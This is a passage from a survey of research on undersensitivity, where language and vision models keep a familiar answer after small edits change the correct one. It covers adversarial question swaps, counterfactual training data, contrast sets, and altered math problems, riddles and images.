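These figures count every altered question that raised the probability, whether or not its correct answer had changed. The hand check by Welbl and colleagues of 100 successful attacks of each kind gives the full breakdown:

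| Altered question | Entity swaps | Word swaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid (a different answer, or none) | 84% | 51% |
| Same correct answer | 5% | 15% |
| Incoherent | 5% | 24% |
| Ungrammatical | 6% | 10% |

A valid example asks when Tuvalu, instead of the United States, withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord.

Multiplying each error rate by its share of valid attacks gives about 46% for entity swaps (0.547 × 0.84) and 48% for word swaps (0.95 × 0.51). This nearly eliminates the large difference between the original rates of 54.7% and 95%. Only 100 attacks of each kind were checked, so the shares of valid attacks are uncertain by about 7 percentage points for entity swaps and 10 for word swaps.

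The discounted rates could be too low because the search stops at its first success. Many questions had several successful alternatives, so a later one might have been valid when the first was not. The rates could also be too high because the standard for validity was lenient. Questions counted as valid included "What percentage of Victorians are Girlish?" and one about Jacksonville's hottest recorded "atm".

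The rate also includes questions that the model originally answered wrong, which the stricter definition of undersensitivity excludes. On the questions that the search attacked successfully, the model's original answers scored 56.4% on exact match and 69.6% on F1. If valid attacks were equally common among right and wrong answers, between a quarter and a third of the questions that BERT answered would meet the stricter definition, which is still a large share for a model trained on tens of thousands of unanswerable questions.

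### Which questions were vulnerable

BERT was less confident about the questions that the search could attack, with an average original probability of 72.9%, compared with 83.8% for the others. The test's design partly explains this gap, because a probability that starts near 1 has little room to rise.

Questions beginning with "What" made up 42.1% of the vulnerable questions and 56.4% of the rest. Welbl and colleagues suggest that the type of answer explains the difference. A "Where" question calls for a place, so a model can often answer it by finding a place in the passage, without using the question's other words. "What" questions reveal less about the type of answer. Swaps of countries, cities and other political places were especially effective, perhaps because the vectors for such names are similar.

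A separate search through existing questions rarely found one that raised the probability, but one case was extreme. Given a passage about the Normans, the model answered "What religion were the Normans?" with "Catholic orthodoxy" at a probability of 0.78. Replacing the question with one about proof systems in computer science raised the probability of that answer to 0.84.

RoBERTa, which has a similar design to BERT but was trained differently, had an error rate of 34.5% at the largest budget. BERT was also vulnerable on 90.7% of the questions on which RoBERTa was vulnerable, but only 17.5% of the exact altered questions found for RoBERTa also raised BERT's probability. So the two models tended to fail on the same questions, but usually with different replacement names.

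### Training on altered questions

Welbl and colleagues tried two defences, both of which add altered questions to the training data with "no answer" as the label. Data augmentation swaps entities at random. Adversarial training uses a short search, with one round of 32 alternatives, to find swaps that succeed against the model in its current state. In both cases the total loss is

L(Ω) + λL(Ω′),

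where Ω is the ordinary training data, Ω′ is the set of altered questions, and L is the usual loss. They set λ to 0.25 after trying values from 0 to 2. Unlike a max-margin loss, which only requires the old answer to become less probable, this loss gives the model a specific answer to learn.

The table shows the error rate for entity swaps at the largest budget, followed by F1 scores on unaltered questions.

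| Training | Error rate | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Data augmentation | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Adversarial training | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Data augmentation gave the lower error rate, but it lowered the score on answerable questions by 4.9 points and raised it on unanswerable ones by 4.7. The overall score stayed the same because about half of the test questions have no answer. If nine in ten had an answer, the same figures would give an overall F1 of about 77 before augmentation and 73 after.

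Some of the improvement may therefore come from a greater readiness to decline, which would lower the error rate even if the model used the question no better. Wrong labels may have contributed. In the hand check, 5% of the entity swaps had left the correct answer unchanged, and training labels such questions "no answer" regardless. (That check covered successful attacks, so the share among random swaps could differ.)

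Performance on answerable questions does not always fall. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, augmentation lowered a smaller BERT model's error rate from 37.3% to 20.8% and raised its F1 on answerable questions from 53.1 to 53.6. Adversarial training lowered the error rate to 29.1% but also lowered F1 on answerable questions by 2.7 points. Welbl and colleagues suspect that adversarial training made the models too specialised in the attacks they trained on.

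Neither defence removed the problem. On the Stanford questions, the augmented model's error rate was 4.5% when the search tried 32 alternatives at each step, but it rose to 18.9% with 256. A larger search would probably find more failures.

### Tests on new names and other data

Welbl and colleagues repeated the attack with a separate set of entities to test whether the models had only learned to reject the particular names used in training. The error rates were 51.7% with ordinary training, 20.7% with augmentation and 23.8% with adversarial training, so the improvement carried over to new names. The researchers did not report how the defended models responded to word swaps.

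Augmentation also raised F1 from 66.0 to 70.3 on AddSent, the dataset with misleading sentences, and from 74.9 to 76.5 on AddOneSent. The preprint gives the AddSent gain as 3.7 points, but the published scores differ by 4.3. Exact match on AddOneSent rose only from 70.1% to 70.2%. Like the augmentation, AddSent relies partly on swapped names, so this test is similar to the training.

Another test examined the shortcut of looking for the right type of answer. Each training passage contained only one candidate of that type, such as a single number for a "How many" question, while the test passages contained several. So a model could learn to pick the only number and ignore the rest of the question. The table gives F1 scores. In the last row, the training and test data come from the same mixture of passages.

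| Training | People | Dates | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One candidate per passage | 63.1 | 58.2 | 48.0 |
| The same, with augmentation | 66.6 | 65.6 | 58.9 |
| Mixed passages | 78.1 | 81.7 | 80.5 |

The paper's abstract reports the gain of 10.9 points on numbers. Augmentation closed about a third of the gap for numbers and dates, and about a quarter for people. With an earlier split of the same data, the gain was 10.0 points for numbers but only 0.3 for people. Training on altered questions teaches the model that finding a number is not enough, but it doesn't fully replace training on passages that contain several numbers to choose between.

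### Reviews and sentence pairs rewritten by people

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had people make the edits instead of programs. They paid crowdworkers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and positive ones into negative ones. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make only necessary changes. One worker changed a "worst" scene to a "wildest" one and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

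Workers also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, changing either the premise or the hypothesis to give the pair a new label. Each revision took four or five minutes and cost $0.65, and the whole study cost about $10,800. Kaushik and colleagues inspected every revised review themselves and rejected about 2%. For the sentence pairs, they had three other workers judge each new label and dropped about 9% of the data.

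The table gives accuracy on the original and revised versions of the test reviews. The linear classifier is a support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each word.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

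Because there are only two classes, a classifier that gets the original right and the revision wrong must have given both the same label. The linear classifier in the first row was right on 80.0% of the originals and wrong on 49.0% of the revisions, so it was undersensitive on at least 29% of the pairs. For BERT, the share was at least 5.2% by the same calculation and at most 17.8%, its error rate on the revisions. BERT's earlier training on general text may explain its advantage.

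Training on both versions works by removing incidental correlations between words and labels. The word "horror" is more common in negative reviews, so a linear classifier gives it a negative weight. A worker who rewrites a horror film's negative review to be positive usually leaves that word in place. The combined data then contains "horror" once with each label, so the word no longer predicts either.

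The sentence pairs were harder. BERT's accuracy was 72.2% on the original pairs and 39.7% on pairs with a revised premise. Even when trained on SNLI's full 500,000 examples, it scored 90.4% on the original pairs and 54.3% on those with a revised premise. Adding revised pairs to the small training set raised accuracy on revised premises to 64.6%.

Kaushik and colleagues also trained a network on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 69.0% of the original pairs correctly, but only 15.4% of those with revised premises. Such a network gives the same answer when only the premise changes, so it mislabels the revised version of every pair it had labelled correctly. The balanced pictures in visual question answering had similarly exposed models that didn't use the picture.

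### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used edited examples for testing instead of training. They recommended that a dataset's creators also make small edits, typically ones that change the correct answer, to some of its test examples. The edited versions of a test example form its contrast set, formally defined as a sample of inputs x′ within some distance ε of the original x, together with their correct labels. In practice, experts judged which inputs were close enough.

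The model's consistency is the percentage of sets in which it gets every example right, including the original. Zhang and colleagues had scored pairs of clipart scenes in a similar way.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes each. The table covers five of the datasets, each with a model that was among the best at the time. In the first two columns of scores, DROP's scores are F1 and the others are percentages.

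| Task | Original | Edited | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Statements about two photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1% |
| Attaching phrases in a sentence (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3% |

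Consistency can't be compared directly between rows. Each film review has one edited version, whereas a BoolQ question has almost five on average, so a model has to get more answers right to count as consistent on BoolQ.

The last row gives the clearest evidence of undersensitivity. The edits changed a noun so that the final phrase had to attach to a different word. For example, the final phrase belongs with "ate" in "We ate spaghetti with forks", but with "spaghetti" in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". The parser got both versions right in 17.3% of pairs, only the original right in 47.4% (64.7 − 17.3), and only the edited version right in 28.7% (46.0 − 17.3). If every phrase had just two possible attachments, getting only one version right means the parser chose the same attachment for both, which it did in 76.1% of pairs (47.4 + 28.7). The same parser scored 95.7% on a standard test of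 English sentences.

To check that the edited examples were not simply harder or badly labelled, team members answered examples that others had written. Their scores on four datasets fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. The largest fall was on Quoref, a set of questions about who or what a passage refers to, where people's scores dropped from 95.2 to 88.4 and the model's from 70.5 to 55.4. Some of the model's loss there may therefore reflect harder or less clear questions.

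Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process because watching a model's answers would steer editors towards its weaknesses. Their figures therefore measure something different from the 54.7% for altered questions. The automatic search tries up to thousands of edits and counts the model as failing if any one of them succeeds, which gives something close to a worst case. Contrast sets measure how a model does on edits that an expert thought worth making. Nobody can write every possible edit, so high consistency doesn't prove that a model is free of undersensitivity.

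### CheckList's directional tests

CheckList, a method for testing language models that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted from software engineering, generates edits from templates and simple rules. Its directional tests specify how a prediction should respond to an edit. Its invariance tests make harmless edits and check for oversensitivity. (The published paper by Welbl and colleagues describes the invariance tests as a check for undersensitivity, but the directional tests fit that description better.)

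In one directional test, the program takes two Quora questions about the same person and changes the name in only one of them. For example, a question about what India thinks of Donald Trump can't be a duplicate of one about what India thinks of John Green. The correct label after the change is therefore nearly certain, and nobody has to read each pair. BERT still classified 35.1% of such pairs as duplicates, and RoBERTa 30.1%. Both models were about 91% accurate on the ordinary test data, above the human score.

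Some directional tests do not measure undersensitivity. One adds a sentence such as "You are lame." to a message to an airline and counts a failure if the predicted sentiment becomes more positive by over 0.1. A system that ignored the added sentence would pass. Google's commercial system failed 34.6% of the time, each time by changing its prediction in the wrong direction.

Ribeiro and colleagues also wrote simple examples from scratch. In one, they gave a BERT model for reading comprehension a passage in which Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor. The model answered "Mark" to the question "Who is not an actor?" It failed every example of this type. The test doesn't include the question "Who is an actor?", but "Mark" is the answer one would expect to it.

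### Essays that keep their scores

In automated essay scoring, unlike the other tasks, damaged text still has a correct answer, because an examiner can give a scrambled essay a low mark. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) studied three neural scoring models in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, using essays by high-school students on eight topics. "Overstable" here means that a large change to an essay barely changes its score. The definition doesn't require an identical score because scores on a scale seldom stay exactly the same.

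The researchers estimated how much each word contributed to the score, then deleted the least important ones. With a quarter of the words gone, the BERT-based model kept 95% of its original agreement with human scores. Deleting 40% of the words changed another model's score by less than 1%. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by 2% to 10%, depending on the model, and about half of the changes were increases. False statements also did little to lower scores. One essay that began with an added falsehood scored 25, 18 and 22 out of 30 from the three models, compared with 24, 18 and 21 without it.

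To check that the scores should have changed, Singla and colleagues showed two experienced raters 50 samples from each test beside the originals. For every kind of edit except replacing words with similar ones, both raters agreed that the score should fall, often because they could no longer understand the essay. For word replacement, they said so in 78% of cases. The raters judged only the direction of the change, so the study doesn't establish how much the scores should have fallen.

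The same models were also oversensitive. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" to essays on one topic raised one model's scores by half the scale on average. Singla and colleagues conclude that a few words largely determine the score, regardless of context, which would explain both faults. To address overstability, they leave the scoring model unchanged and use a separate language model to flag essays whose wording is unusually hard to predict, so that a person can mark them.

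### Does training on edited pairs generalise?

Kaushik and colleagues had reported that BERT trained on original and revised film reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of original reviews. It also did better on Yelp reviews and Twitter messages.

The result was different for natural language inference. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on 8,300 original and revised SNLI pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on only the 1,700 originals, and tested it on MNLI. Adding the revised pairs to the 1,700 originals helped, but the combined set did no better than the 8,300 ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues report that Khashabi and colleagues had found much the same for yes-or-no reading questions.

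One likely reason is that edited pairs repeat most of their words. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in ordinary data of the same size. On a test that added "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which leaves the label unchanged, the model trained on edited pairs did worse than either of the others. Huang and colleagues suspect that workers had often created contradictions by adding a negative word, and that this strengthened an existing shortcut.

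Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a more general explanation. Suppose a premise says that two children are eating pizza, and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis "The two children are eating" to make it a contradiction. The word "two" now appears with both labels. A model trained on many such pairs learns that the verb matters and the number doesn't, so it may keep the same prediction when "two" is later changed to "three". Edits meant to correct undersensitivity to verbs can therefore increase undersensitivity to numbers.

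They illustrate this with a linear model and three groups of features. The first two groups, r₁ and r₂, determine the label, and the third, s, is a shortcut. Editors change only r₁. In the combined data, r₂ and s then have no correlation with the label, so the best-fitting model gives both a weight of zero, discarding one of the two groups it needs along with the shortcut.

Whether this is worse than no editing depends on how much of the useful signal is in r₁. Call that share a, and suppose that the shortcut is as strong as r₁ and r₂ together and that all the features have the same unit noise. The average squared difference from the ideal model's output is then (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) with the edits and 1/6 without them. The two are equal at a = 1/2, so editing does harm if the editors change less than half of the signal. (The paper prints a threshold of about 0.77, which doesn't follow from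 its stated assumptions.)

Joshi and He then trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 SNLI examples. Each set contained either ordinary pairs or originals with one type of edit. The table gives accuracy on different types of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
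| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one type of edit improved results on that type and worsened them on the others. Some of the differences were within the variation between runs, but the fall from 69.3% to 55.0% on negation was larger. The pattern was weaker for yes-or-no reading questions, where training on replaced words also raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. For the same amount of data, a greater variety of edits improved accuracy on MNLI. Welbl and colleagues trained their defences on entity swaps only, so those defences may also do worse on other types of edit.

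Later researchers therefore tried to make the edits better or more varied. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews more freely instead of changing as few words as possible. Training on these looser rewrites improved sentiment classification on familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on the human edits. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that BERT's average accuracy on MNLI was 54.3% when trained on the original examples alone and 63.5% with human-edited pairs. This fits the finding that edited pairs are better than no extra data.

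Results from 2026 are still mixed. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies classifiers that judge the opinion expressed about one feature of a product or service. Training on automatically edited and checked examples raised accuracy from 62.8% to 74.6% on edited test pairs, and from 87.2% to 88.4% on ordinary test data. Less carefully controlled edits raised accuracy on the edited pairs only to 68.7%. In *Macro* (2026), one method of generating edits improved classifiers on two datasets, while a weaker method lowered their accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%.

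*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained models on edits written by language models and tested them on edits made by people. The training generally helped with sorting texts by topic. In natural language inference, it made the English results worse, as the negation test had in 2020, but it helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili when the training edits covered several languages. Most of this research concerns smaller networks, and according to *COFFEQA* (2026), few researchers have studied training large language models on edited pairs.

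## Models that answer from memory, since 2021

Most of the models in the 2020 tests had learned their shortcuts from the training examples for a single task. A model that has been through pretraining, the general training that comes before any particular task, can also recall facts and famous problems with their solutions. If someone alters a familiar question or picture, the model may still give the answer it remembers, even though the correct answer has changed.

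### A changed fact in the passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested for undersensitivity in reading comprehension. They used a program to alter the passage, whereas Welbl and colleagues had altered the question. One passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. The program replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War. Longpre and colleagues use the term "knowledge conflict" for a clash between the input and what a model learned in training.

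The program picks questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. It then replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the dataset. The main model, T5, writes its answers freely, so it can give an answer that isn't in the passage. Longpre and colleagues trained it on Natural Questions, a large set of questions people had asked, each with a passage that a search program had found.

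They counted only the questions that T5 had answered correctly with the original passage. If p_o is the share of these questions that get the old answer after the edit, and p_s is the share that get the new one, the "memorisation ratio" is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

The ratio leaves out answers that are neither the old one nor the new one. Suppose that out of 100 edited passages the model gives the old answer for 20, the new answer for 50 and something else for 30. The ratio is then 20/70, or about 29%, although only 20% of the answers are repeats. Strict matching slightly lowers the ratio. When the old answer was "the Houston Astros" and the model wrote "the astros", this was counted as a different answer.

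The table gives the ratio before and after adding altered passages, labeled with the new answer, to the training data as a remedy. It also gives exact-match scores on unaltered passages.

| Test questions | Ratio, before | Ratio, after | Exact match, before | Exact match, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seen in training | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| New, but with answers seen in training | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
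| New, with new answers | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| About news articles | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

The remedy nearly eliminated repeated answers and improved accuracy on unfamiliar questions. It lowered accuracy only on the training questions, where remembering the answer had helped.

The low ratio for new answers suggests that T5 had memorised most of the repeated answers during its question-answering training, not during pretraining. But on questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose with model size, from below 15% for a version with 60 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. It also rose on questions with new answers for the largest versions.

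The ratio was also higher when the search program often returned training passages without the answer, because the model could then reduce its training loss only by relying on memory. A model that can only copy words from the passage had a ratio near zero, since the edit had removed the old answer. But on questions it had previously answered correctly, it gave neither the old answer nor the new one at least 15% of the time.

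To check the edits, Longpre and colleagues read a sample of passages and marked the words that answered each question. They marked the intended answer in 82% of altered passages and 91% of unaltered ones. A deeper problem is that the US did fight Germany, so "Taiwan" is correct only if the task is to report what the passage states. Someone who wanted a fact about the war would be better served by "Germany". Keeping the old answer is easiest to defend when the edit produces nonsense. When the program put a name where a date or number belonged, the model gave the old answer rather than the new one at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

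### Mathematics problems with a changed condition

Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty when their answers do not depend on outside facts. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students edit 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, which comes from American school competitions. The students edited each problem twice, changing the correct answer both times. One edit, called "simple", usually changed numbers and left the original method valid. The other, called "hard", made the original method fail while changing about as little of the text. A second student checked each new answer.

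In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three are in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second speaker must be sitting next to both the first and the third. The three must still be consecutive, and the person in the middle must also speak second, which has a probability of 1/3, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as if it were the old one and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

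The table covers four of the 18 models. The last column gives the share of all 279 problems for which the model answered the hard version with the correct answer to the original.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Old answer after hard edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 5.0% |
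| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 4.7% |

The hard edits lowered accuracy by 14 to 28 percentage points, but the models rarely repeated the old answer, so most of the drop can't be undersensitivity as it is usually defined. Huang and colleagues intended the hard versions to require more difficult mathematics, and a model may fail on them because they are harder. Separating the two explanations requires counting how often a model repeats the old answer, preferably only on problems it solved before the edit, as Longpre and colleagues did.

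That count can miss cases where a model reuses a memorised method instead of a memorised answer. In another problem, the task is to find all integers n that satisfy an equation. The edited version changes the equation and requires only the smallest n. The correct answer is 10, but o1-mini sometimes gave both 10 and 13. It had solved the new equation but listed every solution, as the original problem required. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or conditions. These rough estimates suggest that memorisation caused more errors than the count of repeated answers indicates.

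### Puzzles that become easier

If a model fails after an edit that makes a problem easier, difficulty can't explain the failure. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 simple written problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level, and changed a key condition in each. In one, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the edited version, they drive away from each other. The question is still how many hours they take to meet, but the correct answer is now that they never will.

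Scores fell by an average of 52 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%, and OpenAI's o1 from 86.1% to 29.9%. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The problem with the cars driving apart does not seem harder than the original. But 32 of the edited problems have no solution, so they test whether a model will say so, and the scores do not show how many wrong answers repeated the answer to the original problem.

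A model might also fail because it overlooks the changed words. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude this possibility in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They wrote 84 altered competition problems and 80 altered puzzles, and had a language model judge from the first 15 paragraphs of each response whether the model under test had understood the conditions. Their main score is the share of correct answers among the responses judged to show that understanding.

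One puzzle alters the famous rabbit problem, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number stays the same. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and answered with the Fibonacci sequence.

Several models in the study can answer either directly or after extended reasoning. On the altered puzzles, reasoning often made them worse:

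| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.2% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 69.4% |

Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of a model's working with the written solutions to the old and new problems. In reasoning models, the share of paragraphs closer to the old solution than to the new one tended to grow as the working went on. This fits the rabbit example, where the model first noted the condition and then found reasons to disregard it.

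These scores are for models from early 2025. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and their altered versions. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which requires no trick because Monday is three days after Friday.

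The models solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 people solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones, so the altered versions were easier for anyone who took them at face value. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to a literal answer, but every other model looked for a trick in more than a third of its answers. All the models answered without extended reasoning, so the results don't show how they would do with it.

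Fascendini and colleagues also linked the failure to memory. They gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue, much as Wu and colleagues had done with mathematics problems. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle and the less often it solved the altered version. General weakness at riddles would not explain this pattern, because it would have lowered both scores.

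A similar failure occurs with the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version in which staying is right, but several models still recommended switching.

### Medical questions without the right option

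Researchers have also altered medical exam questions, but most of these tests measure something other than undersensitivity. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the only correct choice in 68 of them, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. The six models tested included DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, according to PCMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?*. All six had to explain their reasoning.

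Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got 6 of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. Some of these errors may well come from relying on familiar pairings of symptoms and answers, but the test measures whether a model can reject every drug listed. That ability is useful, but it isn't the opposite of undersensitivity. Suppose a question lists drugs A, B, C and D, and B is right. The edit replaces B with "None of the other answers". A model can no longer choose B, so a wrong answer must be a drug it should have rejected both times. A program that always picked the second option would be right before and after the edit.

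*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also reports a substantial fall in accuracy on questions with no correct option. One model, Med-Phi, improved on the Polish versions but not on the English ones. The paper suggests that the model's mainly English training may have interfered with the scoring.

### Animals with an extra leg

Pictures allow a more direct count of repeated answers, because the familiar answer is often a single number. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of well-known things and asked models that take both images and text to count the changed parts. They used an image generator to give birds a third leg and mammals a fifth. They also added a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, changed the number of stars on flags, and removed a piece from a chessboard.

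Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly answered every question about a sample of 66 unaltered images. On the altered images, they averaged 17.05% accuracy and gave the familiar answer 75.70% of the time. For animals' legs, accuracy was only 2.12%. The overall average overstates accuracy on altered images because one of its seven categories, optical illusions, includes unaltered pictures. Excluding those pictures would lower the average to about 13%.

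The models evidently recognised the subjects and knew the usual counts, so this comes close to the direct measure. Some doubt remains because some of the pictures were probably hard to read quickly. People scored between about 45% and 96% on the same test under a time limit.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) showed much more clearly how people compare with models. They generated 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and checked each by hand. They then showed each picture to 25 people for a few seconds. The majority answer was right for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% to 49.5%.

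The newer models scored higher than the 2025 models had on their own test, but the two tests' pictures differ too much for the scores to measure progress. Sonnet 5 was right on 96.9% of ordinary pictures and 47.5% of altered ones. Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), both free for anyone to download, did best on altered pictures. The main tests ran without extended reasoning.

The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong answer for 11.4%. If miscounting were the main problem, the errors would be spread over several numbers. Undersensitivity in the strict sense, where a model gets the ordinary picture right and repeats that answer after the edit, occurred in between 30.7% and 39.1% of pairs. The lower limit (39.1 − 8.4) assumes that the models gave the usual count after the edit in every pair where they had got the ordinary picture wrong, which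 was 8.4% of pairs. Among the pictures that the models first got right, they repeated the old answer roughly 34% to 43% of the time.

The models gave the usual count more often when an edit removed something, such as a dog's leg (64% to 67% of the time), than when it added something (22% to 36%). Replacing a word like "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture.

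The models often contained the information needed to count correctly. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal values of the models' image-processing parts, and it identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. As in Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network, the models' predictions did not use this information.

### Could the model be correcting a typing error?

A person who asks when two cars driving in opposite directions will meet has probably made a mistake, because "when" implies that the cars do meet, and far more people have asked the standard version. A helpful assistant might reasonably answer the question it thinks the person meant, just as a reader would read "depends off" in a support chat as a typo. On this view, the edit did not change the request, so the true label stayed the same.

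Jang and colleagues found that models do sometimes reason this way, attributing an unusual condition to a typing or translation error. One puzzle states that it is not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model decided that this statement was a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi instead.

If charity were the main cause, telling the model that the wording is correct should remove most of the errors. Yan and colleagues added a notice to their problems guaranteeing that the problems contained no mistakes and asking for strictly literal answers.

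| Model | Original | Original, with notice | Edited | Edited, with notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 86.1% | 86.2% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 86.1% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 79.0% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | 26.8% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 44.4% | 20.9% | 31.9% |

The notice raised scores on edited problems by about 5 points on average across all the models, a tenth of the drop the edits had caused. It also made some models too literal. When an original problem asked whether a game was fair, some questioned the definition of fairness and didn't give a definite answer.

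Jang and colleagues got a somewhat larger effect with Qwen3-32B. On altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, three versions of a similar hint raised the model's score from 33.3% to between 38.2% and 45.3%. It scored 75.4% on the unaltered problems. Charity therefore seems to explain some of the errors, but not most of them. A model may also disbelieve the notice, as in the Tower of Hanoi example, but it is then overriding a plain statement of what the person wants, which is no longer charity.

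The pictures provide a cleaner test than altered text, because a fifth leg can't be mistaken for a typo. Alzahrani and colleagues warned both models and people that "some images are digitally altered, so counts may be unrealistic," and asked them to count only what they saw. The models' accuracy on altered pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. People's accuracy barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.8%, because they were already counting what they saw.

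The human results on riddles are weaker evidence against charity than they seem. People took the altered riddles literally, but few of them could have known the originals well, and Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from those who did. Someone who has never heard the riddle about the horse called Friday has no familiar answer to give. A fairer comparison would use people who know the original riddle by heart, and some of them would surely answer "the horse" before reading to the end.

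### Answers without a picture

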